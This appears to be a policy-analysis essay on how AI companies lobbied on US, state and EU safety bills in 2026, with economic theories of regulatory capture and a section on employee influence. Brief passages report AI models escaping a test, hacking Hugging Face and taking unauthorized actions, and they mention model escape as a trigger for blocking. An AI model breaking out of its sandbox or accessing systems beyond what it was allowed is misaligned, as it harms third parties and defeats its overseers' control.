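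Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

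The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it already was, because it also stopped states from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

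Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Commerce Department could not have fixed this later, because the draft did not let it set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Hashim preferred a few of the draft's provisions to those in the FRONTIER Act, including the rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, but judged the draft much weaker overall.

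Anthropic's draft federal bill also fits badly with its support for the Massachusetts bill in August. The federal bill would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation, so if both had passed as written, it would probably have cancelled the state rules Anthropic had praised two months before.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement, in which he said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted and that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into law yet. He conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz objected that lobbyists normally circulate the bill they want legislators to adopt.

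On December 7 Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If so, the chief executive's published views were a poor guide to what his policy staff were showing Congress. Hashim's less charitable explanation was that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety.

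The four-step scale rates stances on pending bills, so it doesn't cover a company's own draft. A draft is better evidence of the terms the company would accept. In 2024, Anthropic's list of terms for SB 1047 was a good guide to its next move. The 2026 draft is probably a less reliable guide, because Anthropic has already said it will change part of the draft.

### Three bills in early December

Since then legislators have written stronger bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three main ones on December 4 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

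| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before a release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
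| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

The SAFE AI Act is also the most demanding. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

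Federal preemption of state law has nearly disappeared from the serious proposals. In June, a bill needed a three-year override to win bipartisan support. By November, Maloy was praising her bill for leaving room for "Utah and other states", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A company that supports one of these bills can no longer be doing so mainly to escape stronger state laws, so its support is easier to interpret.

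So far there is little support or opposition to interpret.

| Company | Stance on the December texts |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | No public position on any of the three |
| OpenAI | No public position on any of the three |
| Google | No public position on any of the three |
| Microsoft | No public position on any of the three |
| Meta | No public position on any of the three |
| xAI | No public position on any of the three |

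The texts were only days old, so some of these entries will probably change soon. OpenAI's September statement was about the July version of the FRONTIER Act, so it doesn't establish the company's position on these texts. Altman and Greg Brockman published a call that week for standards to keep people in control of the future, but that doesn't amount to endorsing a bill.

The companies' own plans give some basis for predicting their positions. Meta will probably object to the MONITOR Act, since Zuckerberg rejects government review before release. Google will probably prefer the revised FRONTIER Act to the other two, since its own plan has no binding government safety standards. Anthropic's framework suggests it would support any of the three, but its leaked draft suggests it would ask for a court to approve each blocking order.

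### The White House accord

The companies have made more definite promises to the White House. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of every kind, as Arnold & Porter (2026) explained in *What's In A Name?*

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. Minimum standards for the six companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

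Meta's signature is the most informative, because Zuckerberg's essay doesn't mention outside audits. Meta will evidently tolerate an auditor under some conditions, but that doesn't mean it would support a law requiring one. A company can leave a voluntary agreement or interpret it loosely, while breaking a law can lead to penalties. It can even cite the agreement as a reason no law is needed.

Refusing would also have been awkward. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONitor Act's licensing as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does, which suggests that the White House has considerable informal control over releases. A company that needs officials' goodwill to launch its next model has a strong reason to sign even if it dislikes the terms. So the accord belongs in a separate category from stances on binding rules. The signatures also can't help a forecaster tell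 companies apart, because rivals as different as Anthropic and Meta signed the same document.

### The EU's code of practice

Companies did take different positions on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The AI Act already imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the code sets out one way to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which covers only the most capable models, requires a safety framework, incident reports and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluation.

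| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but considered the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

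Companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they signed the code. Those that signed can point to the code to show that they comply, while Meta has to show it in some other way. The duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

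A signature therefore shows how a company chose to comply with a law it couldn't avoid, and is weak evidence that the company wanted the law. Meta's refusal to sign is more informative, because Meta gave up an easier way to show compliance. The refusal also fits Zuckerberg's 2026 essay, in which he objects to government review and doesn't mention audits. xAI's partial signature fits Elon Musk's qualified personal support for SB 1047 in 2024.

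OpenAI also tried to use its signature on the EU code to avoid a separate safety framework in California. In August 2025, Lehane wrote to Governor Newsom that California should treat companies that had signed the code as complying with state rules. OpenAI opposed SB 53 during the same months.

### OpenAI's positions from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's record includes every step of the scale within about two and a half years.

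| Date | What OpenAI did | Stance on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 in California | Opposed |
| March 2025 | Asked the White House for relief from state AI laws | No particular bill |
| July 2025 | Said it would sign the EU code | Voluntary commitment |
| August 2025 | Asked California to accept the EU code in place of its own rules | Opposed (SB 53) |
| April 2026 | Backed an Illinois liability shield, SB 3444, and later disowned the shield | Supported, then withdrawn |
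| May 2026 | Testified for yearly audits in Illinois, SB 315 | Supported |
| August 2026 | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 | Request to change an existing law |
| August 2026 | Objected to evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts | Opposed |
| September 15, 2026 | Backed the audit proposal in the FRONTIER Act | Conditional |
| September 29, 2026 | Signed the White House accord | Voluntary commitment |
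| Early December 2026 | Took no side on the three new federal texts | No public position |

Most of the change came between August 2025 and May 2026, so the Hugging Face hack and the staff revolts of autumn 2026 cannot have started it, though they may have pushed OpenAI further.

OpenAI also changed less than the codes suggest. In 2024 it said that the federal government should regulate AI. In 2025 it wanted relief from state laws, and in 2026 it wanted states to copy one another until Congress acted. It objected to Massachusetts partly because the state would depart from the Illinois model. OpenAI preferred a single set of rules throughout, but it became willing to accept stricter ones, moving from voluntary cooperation in March 2025 to mandatory outside audits in 2026.

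The July version of the FRONTIER Act included both audits and preemption, so OpenAI could have supported it in September for either reason. The revised version keeps outside checks but would leave stronger state laws in force. If OpenAI endorses it, audits were probably a large part of why it supported the original. If OpenAI stays silent or asks to restore preemption, the uniform national standard probably mattered more.

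## How far do business interests explain these positions?

A company that sells the same model in every state saves money if every state has the same rules, so cost is enough to explain OpenAI's preference for a single standard. Its support for outside audits is harder to explain that way, because audits add costs. Economists have several theories about why a company might want rules that cost it money.

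### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The best-known theory comes from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler thought regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. An industry can ask the state for money, but limits on new competitors are often worth more, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since it was created in 1938. He expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry.

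Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler overclaimed, according to an otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket. In the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies. Established firms can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis led many smaller banks to close or sell. Peltzman's version fits AI better than Stigler's, because an audit rule could make models safer and also help OpenAI.

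*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by enough. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they stay in business, whereas cutting prices to drive them out means losing money now for an uncertain gain later. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the leading company almost nothing.

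The model has one large company and many small rivals. Suppose a rule raises the rivals' cost of serving one more customer. The rivals serve fewer customers, and the large company can charge more without losing sales. The size of the price increase depends on the large company's market share (s), how strongly the rivals' output responds to price (r), and how strongly customers cut back when prices rise (d). Both r and d are percentage changes in quantity for a 1% change in price.

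price rise = rivals' cost increase × (1 − s)r ÷ [(1 − s)r + d]

If the large company has 60% of the market, r is 2 and d is 1, the fraction is 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44. A rule that adds $1 per customer to the rivals' costs lets the large company raise its price by 44 cents. The company gains from the rule if its own cost per customer rises by less than 44 cents.

The traditional theory of raising rivals' costs dealt with costs that vary with output, as Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs*. An audit fee doesn't fit that theory neatly, because a developer pays the same fee however many customers it has. The fee therefore doesn't change the price unless some rivals close or never start. The claim that large AI developers want audits in order to hurt small ones thus depends on evidence that audits would keep small ones out of the market.

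Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how self-interested companies find allies. While reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules and occasionally feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they gain the bars' customers.

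Under Yandle's theory, safety groups in the AI debate would be the Baptists and the leading developers the bootleggers. But we can't tell from the theory which kind of supporter a company is. Anthropic's leaders, for example, could sincerely fear AI and also run a company that a strict rule would hurt less than its rivals. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

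### A $10 million audit

Suppose a yearly audit costs $10 million regardless of the developer's size, and that one developer has $20 billion in revenue and another has $50 million.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Audit cost if the rule covers everyone | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | $10 million (20% of revenue) |
| Audit cost if the rule exempts revenue below $500 million | $10 million (0.05% of revenue) | Nothing |

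If the rule covers everyone, the burden as a share of revenue is 400 times as heavy for the small developer as for the large one. Suppose the small developer leaves the market and all its customers move to the large one. The large developer gains $50 million in revenue and pays $10 million for its own audit, so it profits from the rule if it keeps more than 20 cents of each new dollar after other costs. If several such rivals left, it would need to keep even less.

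The exemption removes this incentive, because the small developer stays in business and only the large one pays the $10 million. The large developer might still support the rule to reassure customers, to prevent a stricter one, or because its leaders think audits are a good idea, but its motive can't be to drive out the small developer.

A weaker version of the incentive remains near the threshold. A developer whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million suddenly owes $10 million, about 2% of its revenue. That might slow its growth a little, but the burden is much smaller than 20%.

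Stigler's theory also helps explain such exemptions. He argued that small companies have more influence in politics than in the market, so legislators tend to treat them generously. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used each day, while the largest received 3.8%. A revenue threshold in an AI bill may therefore depend more on how many start-ups complained than on what the large developers wanted.

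### Forecasts for five kinds of business

**Developers of closed models** sell access to models that they keep on their own or a partner's computers. A delayed release costs them sales, while a yearly audit is a small fixed cost, so we would expect them to accept audits and oppose liability and anything that delays a release. OpenAI mostly fits this pattern. It backed yearly audits in Illinois and opposed evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts, but it also opposed SB 53, which would have cost it little.

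**Companies that release open weights** can't take a model back or control what people do with it, so their interests should lead them to oppose duties that continue after release and to ask for exemptions. The French developer Mistral fits this prediction. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Some companies belong to more than one type. Google sells access to closed models, but it also joined a July 2026 statement endorsing open-weight models, as Pielemeier and colleagues noted.

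**Chip makers** sell something every developer needs. Stigler expected industries to promote products used with their own, and chip makers benefit when developers train more and larger models. They should therefore care little about audits but a great deal about rules that restrict who can buy chips or how fast AI advances. Nvidia's campaign for looser export controls fits the forecast about chip sales, but it isn't evidence about audits.

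Cloud providers rent computers to developers, so their business interests should lead them to tolerate rules on their customers but resist having to check who those customers are. Microsoft does not fit this forecast, because in its 2023 plan it proposed licences for data centres and accepted an obligation to "know one's cloud, one's customers, and one's content". Someone could argue that such duties benefit Microsoft because small cloud companies would find them harder to meet, but that explanation would be made up afterwards.

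**Venture investors** own parts of many young companies, most of which will build on other people's models instead of training their own frontier models, so we would expect them to oppose rules that cover start-ups or still apply to a model after someone modifies it. Andreessen Horowitz raised both objections in its 2024 letter against SB 1047.

These matches are only modest evidence, because it is easy to write a plausible forecast when the company's stance is already known. The failed forecast for Microsoft is more informative, although Microsoft is not purely a cloud provider, since it also develops models and invests in OpenAI.

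### Do safety rules protect the leading labs?

Aidan Gomez is the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses and governments. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published in September 2026, he accused a few dominant companies of using fear to win control of the rules for everyone else, and called them a cartel. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the leading labs write them.

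His main historical example is bond ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved three rating firms and never published criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms that graded their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms, and they later gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have let developers pay their own evaluators. But evaluators could have certified themselves, so new firms could easily have entered the evaluation business.

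Other critics focus on the labs' request for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Labs that wanted to slow down together might need one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants AI regulated but doesn't want to leave the job to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes an academic version of the charge, arguing that hurried lawmakers who know little about AI will turn for expertise to the dominant companies, which have their own interests.

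Those who accuse the labs of regulatory capture have business interests too. In its submission to the *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Cohere said it competed with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Gomez told Axios (2023) that AI companies serving businesses needed different rules from those serving consumers, a distinction that would have suited Cohere. Wei and colleagues include Marc Andreessen and his firm among the business figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. Business interest can therefore explain the accusers' position as easily as the labs', though the accusation may still be right.

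Size thresholds are the simplest evidence against the charge that AI companies support regulation to keep out smaller rivals. Illinois's audit law exempts developers with $500 million or less in annual revenue, so the companies that testified for it were asking for a requirement that smaller rivals would not face. Anthropic also supported the Massachusetts evaluations, which would apply to leading developers like itself. When its co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act, he complained that it could hurt smaller companies. A company trying to keep out small rivals would have had little reason to raise that objection.

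Training costs are another reason to doubt the charge. One expert told Wei and colleagues that using regulation to keep newcomers out makes no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. A $10 million audit would take a fifth of the small developer's revenue in the example above, but it would add only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, so investors willing to fund the run would probably fund the audit too.

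The industry's history is also evidence against the charge that AI companies support regulation to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. This concession is more credible because the paper argues against a central government regulator for AI, and evidence that companies seek such barriers would have helped its case.

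A developer may benefit even from a rule that binds it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, weak safety standards that apply only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. Suitable standards for both companies commit each to investing in safety, so each can rely on the other, and the product becomes safer and performs better. A lab might want such a rule without wishing to hurt anyone, although the model doesn't show that any lab reasons this way.

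These replies answer the complaint about audit fees much better than they answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. A start-up that is exempt today may have to meet the standard once it grows, and if the leading labs wrote the standard, it will probably match what they already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their current practices into law so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have "to be operating at that level".

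### Capture can also mean weak rules

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more that industry would get weak rules or none than that it would get rules too strict for newcomers. Much of the public argument assumes that regulatory capture takes the second form. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with staff from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

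Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One was the expert who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other thought AI companies had not yet turned their products into successful businesses and so weren't seeking protection. That reason no longer applies, so the same experts might be more suspicious now.

The interviewees most often described influence through agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews) and direct advocacy (13). Agenda-setting includes persuading officials to worry about some harms and not others, or offering a company's own safety policy as the starting point for a law. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured US AI policy. Wei and colleagues warned that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which is a problem for any forecast scored on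 public stances.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety research can help companies avoid binding rules. One of their examples is the argument that tests of AI systems are still immature. OpenAI made this argument in 2023, when it suggested that governments should concentrate on improving the tests. Anthropic made it about SB 1047 in 2024, calling the immaturity of the field "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think such arguments steer governments towards voluntary commitments and make companies the authorities on what counts as safe. They also describe open releases as a means of winning exemptions.

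They do not argue that the tests are useless, and the argument that the tests are immature can be both convenient and correct. A forecaster can learn more by watching whether a company drops that argument as the tests improve. Anthropic backed mandatory evaluations in Massachusetts two years after its SB 1047 letters, while Google still objected that there were no testing standards. Anthropic's behaviour fits a sincere argument better than a delaying tactic, although its leaked federal draft later proposed much weaker checks.

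Companies also invoke competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The belief depends on assuming that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down substantially, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions, noting against the first that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

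OpenAI used rivalry with China as an argument against regulation in March 2025, when it warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Fourteen months later it testified for mandatory audits in Illinois, although the rivalry continued. The argument is therefore a poor guide to what a company will accept later. Companies can use it against almost any rule they dislike, which may be why it is so common. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 examples of patterns linked to capture in 100 news articles, and the most frequent was the claim that regulation stifles innovation.

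### When the theory explains too much

Business interest can explain either support or opposition after the fact, and Stigler's article has the same weakness. He admitted that some regulations clearly hurt the industries they cover, but wrote that these "can be explained by the same theory".

The theory can be tested once a forecaster commits to a particular mechanism before companies respond. None of the leading developers had taken a public position on the three federal bills of early December 2026, so forecasts of their positions can still be proved wrong.

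| Proposal | Forecast from business interest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release (MONITOR Act) | OpenAI and Anthropic both oppose it or ask for a short deadline for decisions | Either supports the bill as written |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow (SAFE AI Act) | Nvidia opposes the limits, because slower training means fewer chip sales | Nvidia accepts them |
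| Liability for a model's unintended actions (SAFE AI Act) | Companies that release open weights object more than companies that don't | Closed developers object just as much |
| Any audit bill with a revenue threshold | Labs that want to keep out small rivals ask for a lower threshold | Labs leave the threshold alone or ask to raise it |

The last forecast is the best test of the barrier-to-entry charge, because a company that wants regulation to burden small rivals needs the rules to cover them. The positions OpenAI and Anthropic took in Illinois already count somewhat against the charge. But their most important competitors are probably each other, Google, Meta and xAI, which are all far too large for a revenue threshold to exempt. A lab could use regulation against those rivals only through what the rule requires, such as a test that it already runs and they don't.

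The first row gives OpenAI and Anthropic the same forecast because their businesses are so similar. Both sell access to closed frontier models and lose money when a release is late. Yet they took opposite sides on SB 53, the Illinois liability shield and the Massachusetts evaluations, and their broad type of business can't explain any of these disagreements.

A more detailed account of the companies' business interests might explain their positions. Anthropic may already do more of what the Massachusetts evaluators would check, so the reviews would cost it less. Its reputation for caution may also help it win customers, and a law that showed the reputation was deserved would benefit the company. However, Anthropic has that reputation largely because its leaders chose to make safety central to the company. Counting the reputation as a business interest would therefore attribute to business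 a difference that began with leaders' ideology. To avoid this, a forecaster could estimate each company's compliance costs from its published safety practices before the company takes a position, and leave its reputation out of the estimate.

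## Can employees change what their company lobbies for?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell very similar products but have taken opposite sides on several AI bills. Their employees might account for some of the difference, if employees can influence what a company lobbies for. Staff have changed some of what AI companies do, but examples of them changing a company's stance on a bill are much harder to find.

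### How staff views could reach a lobbyist

Employees' strongest leverage is probably the threat to leave. Top AI researchers are so scarce that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

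After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, hundreds of employees and managers threatened to quit unless he returned, and he was back within days (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). But those employees were defending their chief executive, and they were unusually united. An audit bill would probably divide them, and few people would give up a very well-paid job over it.

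Employees can also argue their case inside the company. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1, 2026, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a blog post about the company's views on AI policy. A preview lets staff object before a position becomes public, though executives may also use one to prepare staff for a decision they have already made.

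Staff can reach legislators directly with a public letter, which might help a bill pass even if the company's lobbyists keep fighting it.

Employees can also agree with their company's positions without having influenced them, because founders tend to hire people who share their views. Anthropic is therefore a poor test of employee influence. OpenAI is a better one, since some of its researchers donated to oppose the side that its president, Greg Brockman, was funding.

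### Contracts, training runs and a cancelled gift

The best-known staff protest in the industry was over a contract. By April 2018, more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to pull the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google continued to do other work for the military, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons.

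The protesters asked Google to change its own conduct, not to lobby for limits on military AI, so the case has little bearing on legislation. Employees can also influence contracts more easily than lobbying. A company can end a contract without anyone else's agreement, and it can't easily fulfill one if its engineers refuse to do the work. Lobbying needs only a small policy team and some outside firms, who can continue even if researchers object.

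The more recent evidence is also mostly about conduct. Curi reported that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon in 2026. That September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps, partly in response to employees' concerns, to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. OpenAI gave a different explanation in its policy newsletter, saying it was slowing some of its most advanced training runs because of what its research suggested future models could do.

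Brockman's political giving is closer to lobbying. At the end of September 2026 he told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, and he called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Employees had criticised the donations for months, so they very likely influenced his decision. But the money was his own, not OpenAI's, and Leading the Future kept what he and his wife had already given. Three weeks later it was still spending millions to elect members of Congress who oppose restrictions on AI (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*).

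### Staff letters on regulation

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The group asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish staff who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while government oversight was weak. California later included protections for AI whistleblowers in SB 53, a bill that OpenAI opposed.

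A larger group, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a statement supporting SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). OpenAI and Meta had already opposed the bill, and neither is known to have changed its position afterwards. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill less than a month after the statement.

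That statement was a weak test of staff influence, because it came out on September 9, after the legislature had passed the bill and only the governor was left to lobby. The signatories also included former employees, who could no longer threaten to leave.

The largest letter so far is "Pacing the Frontier", which staff of several rival companies published on July 28, 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do much of the work of building their successors, faster than people could understand or control. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

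*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on the blog thezvi, reproduced a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatories that evening with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

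Google DeepMind's share is probably too high, because some of the signatories work elsewhere in Google. The order matches how friendly the three companies have been to AI safety bills, but hiring could produce that order just as easily as staff influence. Meta fits the pattern less well, because at least 62 of its employees signed, including its chief scientist, yet Mark Zuckerberg rejects government review of models before release.

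OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately, but this may not be due to staff pressure alone, because some of the companies' most powerful people had signed it themselves. They included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. A day after the letter was published, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore evidence of the leaders' ideology as well as the workforce's.

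Endorsing the letter also committed a company to little, because it could still oppose every bill then before Congress. The signatories hadn't named a bill or asked any company to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

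### Did staff move OpenAI in September 2026?

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that Congress should act before it adjourned and that OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially" raised the safety bar. He also endorsed four California bills. Six days later, he backed the outside audits in the FRONTIER Act.

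Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) exaggerated how much OpenAI's position had changed. By May, OpenAI had already endorsed mandatory audits in Illinois, as Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported. Lehane was concentrating on the states then because Congress was deadlocked. The change that needs explaining is his decision to start pressing Congress for binding rules in September.

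| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI backs yearly audits in Illinois |
| June | Anthropic starts promoting its plan for a federal agency that could block models |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face |
| July 23 | Members of Congress introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| July 28 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53, but opposes the Massachusetts evaluations |
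| September 3 | Sponsors of state AI safety laws call the summer's incidents a "warning shot" |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and criticises both companies |
| September 9 | OpenAI calls for mandatory federal rules |
| September 15 | OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act's audits |

The most direct evidence of staff influence comes from OpenAI researchers and other employees, who told Curi that they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. They may be right, but people like to take credit for changes they wanted, and the change they described was in state policy. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has a lot of internal debate, but that its policy ultimately depends on how quickly its technology is advancing.

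OpenAI has a reason to prefer that explanation, since admitting that staff had forced a change would invite more pressure. Its account of its past positions also isn't entirely reliable. Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", although the company opposed it in 2025. He did acknowledge that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills, and he attributed the change to a recent jump in its models' capabilities.

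One researcher's views reached the policy team. Lehane cited an essay in which Pachocki wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution". Lehane also wanted shared standards for when AI development should slow or stop, an idea similar to one in a statement Pachocki and his colleagues had signed six weeks earlier. But Pachocki is the chief scientist and part of the company's leadership, so his influence doesn't show that ordinary engineers have any.

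Coxon's resignation probably came too late to have much effect on OpenAI's policy. He posted about it on the evening of September 8, and Lehane published a long statement on federal, state and international policy the next day. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also been enlarging its policy team before the resignation. The attention Coxon received might still have affected the timing or wording of Lehane's statement.

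The Hugging Face hack had a more visible effect. Lehane proposed requiring AI companies to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models break into, a rule OpenAI had first suggested to California in August. The company seems very unlikely to have made that request without the hack. State legislators also used the summer's incidents to argue for stricter rules, as in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

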